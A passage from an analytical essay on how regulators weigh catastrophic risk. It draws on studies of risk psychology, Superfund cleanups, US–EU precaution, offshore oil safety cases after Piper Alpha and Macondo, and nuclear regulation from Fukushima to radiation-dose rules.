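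That exception matters for regulation because, as Sunstein emphasises, banning a technology usually carries risks of its own. However, the evidence for the exception is not firm. On a second measure, the gap shrank but did not disappear when both options were risky, and two studies supplied more than half of the choices between risky options. Individuals choosing between gambles also differ greatly from an agency with statisticians, lawyers and a budget. The experiments make it plausible that regulators neglect hazards they know mainly from an uneventful record, but do not measure how often that happens.

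### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) applies this kind of psychology to catastrophes and describes how people misjudge and mismanage those that are too rare to learn from. This problem differs from a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, in which people each gain by taking more from a shared resource until they ruin it. In those cases, societies often learn from the early losses and agree on limits.

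Wiener names three main sources of neglect. One is the "unavailability heuristic", the tendency to neglect dangers that nobody remembers, which Sunstein also describes. Another is mass numbing, where concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The third is legal underdeterrence. The threat of damages does little to restrain a company if the harm would far exceed its assets, and even less if the courts might not survive the disaster.

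In a lecture on the same argument, summarised in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener says that the best reason to act in advance is that regulators cannot learn from experience, rather than that they are uncertain. They can handle an uncertain harm by trial and error if it is small and recurs, but not if the first error is ruinous, so on this view a precautionary default should be narrower than many supporters of precaution want. Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe may raise the risk of another.

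This account offers reasons why neglect might happen but does not include a count of regulators' decisions. Wiener also observes that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the public worries more about familiar, well-publicised risks. An agency staffed by experts might therefore recognise the danger but lack the money or political support to act. A statutory default could still help such an agency by giving it authority rather than correcting its judgment.

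### Superfund and publicised small risks

The evidence for overreaction is strongest for small risks that get a lot of attention. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then falls steadily as memories fade. People who live on flood plains are much less inclined to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Sunstein expects the same habit to distort regulation, but this evidence concerns householders' decisions rather than regulators'.

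Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, tested officials more directly. They studied 130 sites in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste. They used regressions to see whether efficiency, political factors, and known biases in how people perceive risk explained the level of risk that the Environmental Protection Agency aimed for at each site and the cleanup cost per cancer case averted.

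Politics and the biases largely explained the target risk levels. Officials showed signs of the availability heuristic and of anchoring, the habit of staying too close to an initial figure. They also did not distinguish between risks to people living at a site and risks to people who might live there one day. Viscusi and Hamilton analyzed the cost per cancer case using quantile regression, which can estimate a factor's effect separately for efficient and inefficient cleanups. Political factors mattered most for the least efficient cleanups.

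The best-known cost figures come from the same researchers' companion study of 150 sites. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, the agency was spending $2.2 billion at these sites to avert 731 cases of cancer, or about $3 million a case, but the cost per case varied widely. At half of the sites, the cleanup would avert less than a tenth of a case. At 101 of the 145 sites where it would avert any cancer, it cost more than $100 million a case. Only 14 of the 150 sites had people living on them.

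These figures count only cancer, not other illnesses or damage to nature, though other benefits would have to be very large to justify the most expensive cleanups. The figures also cover only one programme and cleanup plans that the agency chose in 1991 or 1992. *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the researchers hoped to influence Congress's debate about renewing the law.

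It is less clear that regulators' own judgment was to blame. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* attributes the programme's problems partly to the legislation and partly to how officials applied it. In 1986 Congress told the agency to seek permanent remedies and meet strict standards. Superfund therefore resembled a precautionary rule, and some of the excess is evidence against such rules rather than against case-by-case judgment.

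Hansen and Tickner list the Superfund sites among their 28 real risks. This doesn't contradict Viscusi and Hamilton, because waste can be dangerous and still cost far more to clean up than the danger warrants.

### Comparing America with Europe

Another approach is to compare how two governments treat the same hazard. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argued that the United States had generally been stricter than Europe until about 1990, and Europe stricter since. He based this on case studies of food safety, air pollution, chemicals and consumer products, and in some of them he found a complete "flip-flop".

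Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reply that Vogel chose prominent cases and that most hazards do not fit his pattern. They drew a random sample of 100 from 2,878 health, safety and environmental risks they had gathered from the literature, and scored how early and how strictly America and Europe had regulated each one between 1970 and 2004. For about a third of the risks, the two were equally precautionary throughout. For another 20% or so, one was always stricter, and these cases were split almost evenly between America and Europe. For the rest, relative strictness changed, and it shifted towards Europe only slightly more often than towards America. Five of the 100 risks showed Vogel's flip-flop.

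Vogel answered that he was interested in important health and safety risks that businesses cause, and that weighting the sample by importance would show a larger shift towards Europe. Wiener and colleagues found that businesses had caused at least 80 of their 100 risks, and that the five flip-flops made up only 6% of those. They also point out that two of the largest causes of death, tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, were subject to stricter American rules after 1990. Climate change is an important case in Vogel's favor. Wiener and colleagues have the better evidence about the typical risk, but they did not weight their sample by importance, so Vogel's point remains partly open.

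Neither side measured whether regulators were too cautious or too lax, and two equally strict governments can both be wrong. The sample also covers official standards but not their enforcement. Still, American and European regulators differed at some point on about two-thirds of the risks, although both had access to much the same science. Some of those differences may reflect different values or circumstances, but it is hard to believe that none were errors. Wiener and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to particular crises, institutions and political actors. If so, the direction of error varies from hazard to hazard, and a default for all new technologies would often push regulators in the wrong direction.

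### What this means for catastrophes

None of these researchers measured how regulators treat catastrophic risks as a class, and results for ordinary risks may not apply to them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser explain in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (2012) that the worst catastrophes may be far larger than the rest. If a study counts each of 100 risks once, it could therefore give a single catastrophic risk the same weight as any other, even if that risk matters more than the other 99 combined.

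The clearest case of a feared catastrophe among the 88 alleged false alarms is the swine flu campaign. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic followed, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme, after reports linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December, 107 cases of the syndrome had been reported, including six deaths.

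The alarm was false, but the decision to act on it may have been reasonable. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. Leaving aside side effects and inflation, a $135 million programme would pay for itself if it had a 3.5% chance of preventing a loss of that size. If a government sensibly guards against dangers with a 5% probability, 19 out of 20 alarms will be false, so a long list of false alarms would not show that it overweights catastrophes. The officials' handling of the alternatives is easier to criticise. One adviser proposed making and storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

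A record without catastrophes is equally weak evidence about whether regulators underweight catastrophic risks. Suppose regulators ignore 20 independent hazards, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. They would have a 37% chance of getting through 50 years without one, and could easily mistake their luck for good judgment.

The premise that regulators underweight catastrophe is therefore based more on psychology and political reasoning than on regulators' records. This is true even for unprecedented dangers, where the premise is most credible. Counting outcomes probably won't settle the question, because there have been too few catastrophes. Investigators can learn more from what officials knew before a disaster or a scare, which precautions they considered, and why they chose as they did.

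## Offshore oil: from Piper Alpha to Deepwater Horizon

After a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, Britain adopted a strict precautionary default under which nobody may run an offshore oil or gas installation until the regulator has accepted the operator's case that it is safe. The American default favoured permission, and officials used it to exempt the Macondo well from detailed environmental review a year before the well blew out in 2010 and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

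### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, in the British North Sea, restarted a pump after maintenance. Condensate, a light, highly flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, leaked out and exploded. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* recounts that three more explosions followed as the pipelines to neighbouring platforms ruptured. Within two hours, 167 people had died. Sixty-one survived, some by jumping 175 feet into the sea from the helicopter deck.

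Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and found management failures behind the leak. According to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he recalled at a conference 25 years later that the platform had no procedure for shift handovers, that workers often ignored the permit system for dangerous jobs, and that managers had not acted on the lessons of earlier accidents.

British regulation at the time was prescriptive: officials specified the equipment and procedures a platform should have. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp describe in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* how this encouraged a compliance mentality. A company that had followed the rules had little reason to ask what could go wrong on its own platform. In 1980 a committee considered whether the recently created Health and Safety Executive (HSE) should regulate offshore safety, but preferred the Department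 of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production.

Cullen's report appeared on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations. The government accepted them at once, according to Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary debates. HSE took over offshore safety, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. From 30 November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

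### How a safety case works

The British safety case rule has all four parts of a precautionary default. It applies to every offshore installation, so officials do not first have to decide whether one looks dangerous. The operator must supply the evidence, and must show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The installation may not operate until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts its safety case. Railways also use safety cases, and some AI developers have begun to use them.

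An operator first describes the installation, including its layout, equipment and safety management system. It then looks for major hazards, which are events that could kill many people at once, such as a gas explosion, a ship collision or a structural collapse.

The operator then estimates how likely these events are and how many people they would kill. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives the results for 13 installations. For a 1978 steel platform with 155 people on board, the operator estimated the individual risk of death at 3.9 in 1,000 a year. HSE doubled the number of people to include the crew on shore leave, so the expected deaths were 310 × 0.0039, or 1.2 a year. Planned improvements would cut the individual risk to 0.83 in 1,000 and the expected deaths to about 0.26 a year.

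To show that the remaining risk is ALARP, the operator must consider further precautions and either adopt them or justify leaving them out. HSE's specialists then look for weaknesses in the case and send the operator written notes about them. By March 1995 they had sent 588 notes about serious problems, 13 of which operators had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform as a result. Another could not show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable, so it withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

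Outright refusal seems to have been rare. By then HSE had finished assessing the safety cases for 92 existing installations and had accepted 89. The other three were awaiting formalities or did not legally need acceptance. The default therefore worked mainly by making operators improve their installations. HSE thought the prospect of its scrutiny might have had as much effect as the scrutiny itself, but it could not measure this.

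Operators also have to keep the safety case up to date, at first by resubmitting it every three years. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) explains that under the 2015 regulations, they must revise it whenever knowledge or operating conditions change, and that HSE must still accept a case before an installation can operate. HSE also sends inspectors offshore, and made 114 inspections in 2021.

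### An ALARP calculation

The ALARP test comes from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. The Court of Appeal's ruling, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, required an owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may refuse a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has a life of 25 years. To calculate the benefit of eliminating the risk, HSE multiplies the number of victims by the value of preventing one such death or injury (in 2003 prices), by the annual chance of an explosion and by the plant's life in years.

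| Harm | Victims | Value of preventing one | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company could refuse to spend more than £9,283. Under ALARP it may have to spend several times as much. The multiple, called the disproportion factor, rises with the risk and the severity of the accident. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

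No formula sets the factor, but HSE has used rules of thumb that allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and 2 to 10 for risks to the public. With a factor of 3, the limit in the example would be about £28,000.

If a measure would cost £150,000, or 16 times its benefit, the company seems entitled to refuse it even if the limit is 10 times the benefit. But HSE warns that the inputs to these calculations may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and it does not find a refusal compelling unless the cost is at least three times the limit. Because this uncertainty counts against the company, the measure would have to cost about £280,000 for a refusal to be convincing, unless the company has already used pessimistic inputs.

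The disproportion factor makes the degree of caution explicit, but it multiplies a probability that someone still has to estimate. If the company put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 100,000, its spending limit would fall from £93,000 to £9,300. If it overlooked the explosion, the limit would be zero. HSE guards against this by requiring sound engineering and either established good practice or an alternative that is at least as effective, whatever the cost-benefit analysis shows.

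### Deaths and leaks since the regulations

In HSE's 1995 evaluation, the operators' estimates for the 13 installations implied 4 deaths a year before improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

These forecasts look high. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, the industry could have expected 50 deaths a year before the improvements and 15 afterwards. HSE recorded four deaths in the decade from 2012 to 2021. The forecasts allow for rare disasters that did not happen in that decade, and the sample may have had too many old platforms, but some operators were probably also pessimistic.

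Deaths had been much more common in the early years. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*, puts them at 400 in 25 years, including those on Piper Alpha. Excluding those, the average was about nine a year. Oil and Gas Advancement reports eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15. The comparison is rough because HSE's figures leave out most helicopter crashes and Woolfson's may not.

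Britain has not had another disaster like Piper Alpha. But even if safety had not improved and such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, Britain would have had a 27% chance of avoiding one from 1992 to 2025.

Leaks of oil and gas are more informative because they are common, and a large one can start a fire like Piper Alpha's. HSE's data begin in October 1992 (*Hydrocarbon releases system*), too late to compare leaks before and after the regulations. But they show a long decline in major and significant releases, from 113 in 2001/02 (HSE, *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*) to 47 in 2012 and 16 in 2021. Provisional figures from OEUK, the industry's trade body, include no major releases in 2024 or 2025 (*Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025*, 2026).

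The industry was shrinking over the same period. Production peaked at the equivalent of 4.5 million barrels of oil a day in 1999, and HSE's figures imply about 1.4 million in 2021. The leak rate, counting leaks of all sizes, was the same in 2021 as in 2012, at 67 for every million barrels a day of production. However, the 2021 total includes 22 leaks of substances such as diesel and helicopter fuel, a category with no entries in 2012. Without those, the 2021 rate would be about 51.

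Acheampong and colleagues tried to isolate the trend with a regression that compared the number of leaks with the number of installations from 1995 to 2011, allowing for the installations' type, age, location and water depth. Leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. But the trend was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added the price of oil, which affects how much companies spend on their platforms and how hard they run them. The decline was real, but the regression does not establish that the safety cases caused it.

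Much else had changed after Piper Alpha. In 1989 the government ordered companies to fit emergency shutdown valves to pipelines, and in 1995 it issued new rules on fires and explosions. Companies also made repairs of their own. When researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for HSE, nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Some of those ten may have acted because they knew from the report that the regulations were coming.

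By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying with the regulations. HSE's economists had expected costs of about £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion over 15 years, and benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion. Only £1.1 billion of the benefits was expected to come from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the rest from fewer ordinary accidents. On these figures, reducing the risk of another Piper Alpha would not have justified the regulations by itself. A cost-benefit case for a precautionary default can therefore depend on its everyday benefits, and defaults for some other technologies may not have such benefits.

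### The exemption of the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon killed eleven workers as the crew finished drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* (2013) puts the spill at nearly five million barrels of oil.

The regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, it had to study projects whose environmental effects might be significant. The law also allows categorical exclusions, which exempt kinds of activity that an agency has decided in advance will rarely do significant harm. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* lists four times the agency considered effects relevant to Macondo. The agency produced two full impact statements and a shorter assessment, then gave a categorical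 exclusion to BP's exploration plan, the first step that would involve drilling.

The agency granted the exclusion on 6 April 2009, after the three earlier reviews had concluded that a massive spill was unlikely, according to the news story *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2010). BP was lobbying to expand such exemptions eleven days before the explosion.

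After the spill, the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the White House, examined the well's permits as a case study. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010) summarises its findings. The leasing agency had done a cursory and over-optimistic analysis of oil spills when it planned its leasing programme and sold the leases, and then exempted the exploration plan from detailed environmental review. BP had considered a much larger spill in its response plan, but that plan was separate from the environmental analysis.

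Officials may have been right that a massive spill was unlikely, but they were wrong to treat that as a reason not to examine the risk. Even a small chance of so large a loss can justify a good deal of study and some extra safety equipment.

The Congressional Research Service adds that the agency appears to have followed its own procedure. If so, the procedure was at fault. Officials who follow a flawed procedure can repeat the same error across many cases, and they have little reason to check for it.

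A fuller environmental review might not have prevented the blowout. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, and concluded that the disaster was preventable. It found risk management failures so systematic that they cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. It urged the Interior Department to develop an approach similar to the North Sea safety case.

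The department had already chosen a different reform in October 2010, when it required offshore operators to run a safety and environmental management programme that covers hazard analysis, training and emergency plans. It later added independent audits. The main difference from Britain is still that operators do not have to persuade the regulator to accept a full safety case for the installation before they start, although they do need government approval for their drilling plans and permits.

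### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The most damaging evidence against safety cases comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the loss for the government in *The Nimrod Review*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

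The document had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They set out to document its safety and did not look hard enough for reasons to doubt it.

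The engineer Nancy Leveson regards this as a weakness of the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she criticises the evidence that regulators accept when they certify systems. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), she sees a danger of confirmation bias, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She also worries that regulators will adopt the author's way of thinking when they read the argument. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

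This criticism concerns the central feature of the precautionary default, which is that it moves the burden of proof to the operator. The operator must then look for dangers even though it has the most to lose from finding them. It also knows the installation best, so a regulator that did all the analysis itself would be less biased but probably less well informed.

Defenders of safety cases reply that other methods are also prone to confirmation bias. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from this bias, if it is such a serious problem. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that assessors work much the same way with or without safety cases, and that companies submit the same evidence under both systems. These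 are practitioners' impressions, but they suggest that abandoning safety cases would not remove the bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the claim that engineers only write them at the end of development, when it is too late to change the design. But they find the worry about confirmation bias credible, and note that few researchers have tested whether safety cases work.

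Most of the proposed remedies would require someone to look for danger. Leveson wants analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the documents "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the system's operator write them. In the North Sea, HSE's specialists are supposed to challenge the operator's argument. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, so appointing a reviewer is not enough if the reviewer shares the author's assumptions.

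Offshore operators have had some of the same problems. Managers in the 1995 evaluation complained of bureaucracy and said they often hired outside contractors for the numerical risk assessment. Nearly a quarter of the workers surveyed thought safety cases were instructions from HSE. Safety cases may therefore have had little influence on their daily work, although 72% of those surveyed said the requirement made them more confident that someone was managing the risks.

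A good safety case also does not guarantee good maintenance. In 2021, HSE inspectors rated 26% of the topics they checked offshore as poor or worse. Astutis, a safety training firm, reports that the share was 30% in 2024, even though nobody died that year. At an HSE meeting with the industry and unions (HSE, 2025), a union representative said that companies were not clearing maintenance backlogs and that some workers were afraid to raise concerns.

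### Changing the rule and changing the regulator

Before both Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, the agency in charge of safety also had an interest in production. Britain's Department of Energy wanted the oil, and the US Minerals Management Service sold leases and collected the government's revenue from them. Powerful parties gained from drilling, while disaster was uncertain, which fits Steel's account of why governments delay precautions. These cases are evidence that regulators underweighted catastrophic risk in offshore oil, but two disasters cannot show how often regulators elsewhere make the same mistake.

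In Britain after 1992, an operator also could not run an installation until it had studied rare disasters closely, whereas American officials could let drilling go ahead without such a study by relying on a general finding that these disasters were unlikely. British operators produced analyses they might otherwise have skipped, and some managers told the Aberdeen researchers that the work had revealed risks they had not known about. This supports Dana's expectation that a precautionary rule generates information.

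It is harder to tell how many lives the change saved, because Britain moved the burden of proof and replaced the regulator at almost the same time. The new regulator may have mattered as much as the new rule. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists several criticisms of safety cases, including the law professor Rena Steinzor's objection that they depend on the regulator's culture. If the Minerals Management Service had received a safety case for Macondo, it might well have accepted a weak one.

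Comparing Britain directly with America has further problems. The British safety case mainly addressed danger to workers, whereas the American exemption was from environmental review. Piper Alpha was a production platform with a large crew, and Macondo was an exploratory well in much deeper water. Both cases are also well known because of their disasters, so they provide little evidence about countries that had prescriptive rules and no disaster.

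Offshore oil suited a precautionary default in some respects. Most installations could meet the standard after improvements, so the rule stopped few useful ones. Engineers already understood fires, explosions and structural failures fairly well. Small leaks are common, so HSE can check how well an operator controls its hazards before a catastrophe happens. If a technology gave no such warning signs, a regulator that required safety cases would have to rely much more on the operator's argument.

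## Nuclear power: too little caution and too much

Governments have been both too lax and too cautious about nuclear power. Japanese regulators let the Fukushima Daiichi plant run with weak defences against tsunamis until one wrecked it in March 2011. Japan and Germany then shut down reactors as a precaution, and economists estimate that many people died because the replacement electricity was more expensive or more polluting. For 50 years, American regulators have made companies reduce radiation doses that may already be harmless.

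### The wave TEPCO calculated in 2008

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and had raised the figure to 5.7 metres by 2002. That year a government panel of earthquake researchers warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such a tsunami could reach up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

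TEPCO's managers doubted the calculation. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method and built no new defences while they waited. They told the regulator about the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, one of the largest earthquakes on record sent a wave of about 14 to 15 metres over the site and flooded the emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

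In 2012, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by the Japanese parliament, called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The agency that regulated the plant belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity, yet the agency never made the company act. Britain's Department of Energy and the US Minerals Management Service had similar conflicts of interest before their countries' offshore disasters.

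The managers had some grounds for doubt. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable for damages, because the earthquake was so much bigger than the predicted one that a sea wall built to the 2008 figures would probably not have kept the water out. But TEPCO could also have waterproofed the generators or put spare ones on higher ground, which would have been worthwhile even if it doubted the calculation.

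Suppose the managers had given the calculation a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that if it was right, such a wave would come once every 500 years on average. The chance of a disaster over the next 20 years would then have been about 0.4%. If an accident would cost ¥20 trillion, roughly the government's later estimate for Fukushima, the expected loss was ¥80 billion, enough to pay for many generators. By waiting to act until the engineers answered, TEPCO in effect treated the chance as zero.

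### Every dose counts

Nuclear plants in normal operation expose people to very little radiation, and regulators have to decide how much risk such small doses carry. Most use the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

The model is very hard to test at low doses. The US limits are 5 rem of radiation a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. Suppose 10 rem adds one percentage point to a person's lifetime chance of cancer, which is close to the US National Academies' estimate. If 100,000 people each received 0.1 rem, the model would predict ten extra cancers. But about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), so the expected number of cases would rise from 40,000 to 40,010. Researchers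 could not detect that increase, because chance alone typically moves the total by about 155 in either direction. If each person received 10 rem, there would be 1,000 extra cases, which a good study could find.

Critics of the linear model point to the lack of visible harm. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes a July 2025 review by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, who concluded that studies had generally not shown significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly. They also cited evidence that cells repair damage from low doses. They would drop the model, limit workers to 5 rem a year, and raise the public's limit fivefold to 0.5 rem. The average American already gets about 0.62 rem a year, half from natural sources and half from medical scans. Living within a few miles of a nuclear plant adds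 about 0.0001 rem.

The lack of significant results is weak evidence of safety, though, because a study of low doses would probably find nothing even if the linear model were right. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, cites a 2020 analysis of studies of doses of 10 rem or less. The analysis concluded that if there is a safe threshold, it is no higher than 1 rem. That is a tenth of the Idaho figure and well below what a worker may legally receive in a year.

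The NRC had defended the linear no-threshold model before, in 2021, when it rejected three petitions from critics, including some who believe low doses of radiation are good for people. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* lists the bodies that supported the model, among them the National Academies and the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

The linear model is a precautionary default, much like the toxicologist's factor of 100. When the NRC revised its standards in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, and it chose the model as a matter of policy until there was convincing evidence of a threshold. But studies of exposed people can hardly provide that evidence, because the ten extra cancers are undetectable. Unless biologists settle the question in the laboratory, almost nobody can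 meet the NRC's condition for dropping the model.

### As low as reasonably achievable

If every dose does some harm, as the model assumes, a company that obeys the limits is still causing harm it could avoid. American operators must therefore also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that this obliges them to keep reducing doses even when they are already under the limits. Regulators around the world have adopted ALARA, which resembles the ALARP test for British oil platforms.

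The usual complaint about ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", is that nobody knows when a dose is low enough. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares it to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule that everyone must drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that the idea was fair but that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures. NRC officials also write that companies came to feel obliged to use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the gain, partly for fear of enforcement. The agency publishes a dollar value for averting radiation, which could serve as a stopping point, but companies generally spend well above it.

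Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that without ALARA companies would lose their incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. If the linear model is right, Nieh's comparison also makes the limits sound safer than they are. On the assumption used above, a worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 20 years would see their chance of cancer rise by 10 percentage points. The NRC accepted some risk in 1991, when it aimed for a limit at which a worker's risk of dying would roughly match that in other industries.

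The critics have a better case on doses to the public. If a million people living near nuclear plants each received an extra 0.0001 rem a year, this would cause one cancer among them every ten years, even under the linear model. Halving the dose would prevent one cancer every 20 years, and a company could spend very little on that before the money would save more lives elsewhere. So a rule that makes sense for workers near the limit can waste money when applied to the plant's neighbours.

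### How much regulation added to building costs

The dose rule seems to account for little of the high cost of American reactors, which nuclear power's supporters often blame on regulation. The NRC expects its 2026 proposal, which would abolish ALARA and relax several other requirements, to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's more than 50 nuclear plants, and none to hospitals and other users of radioactive materials, each plant would save less than $200,000 a year, compared with the billions it costs to build a large reactor.

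That estimate leaves out savings the agency could not quantify. Nieh expects little change at existing plants and larger gains for companies designing new, smaller reactors, which could work faster if they knew exactly what protection they had to provide. This may be true, but nobody has built enough of these reactors to check.

Safety regulation as a whole probably cost more. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of American data and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of the increase. Some of the supervision may have been a response to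 regulation, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that construction costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some. Because those countries also kept radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, that principle cannot by itself explain why American reactors became so expensive. The way American officials applied it, or other American rules, might be part of the explanation.

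### Deaths from dearer electricity in Japan

All of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012. Two at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned imported coal, oil and gas instead, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because higher prices led them to use less heating.

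Their method depends on differences between regions. Each of the ten regions had a single company that supplied all its households and needed the government's permission to change its rates. Before the accident, nuclear plants supplied between zero and 44% of a region's electricity, so prices rose by different amounts and at different times. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by 15% in Chugoku, where nuclear plants had supplied 3% of the electricity.

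The economists used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that when electricity prices rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity two months later. They also found that each hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour at 15–19°C, or about 0.67% for a full day. A 10% higher electricity price increased this effect by about a third. Prices made no significant difference in milder weather, which fits the explanation that people were heating their homes less.

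The economists calculated from these results that higher prices caused 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if the rest of the country responded the same way.

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Radiation from the accident (projected) | 130 |
| Evacuation (to March 2015) | 1,232 |
| Dearer electricity, 21 cities (2011–2014) | 1,280 |
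| Dearer electricity, all Japan (2011–2014, extrapolated) | over 4,500 |

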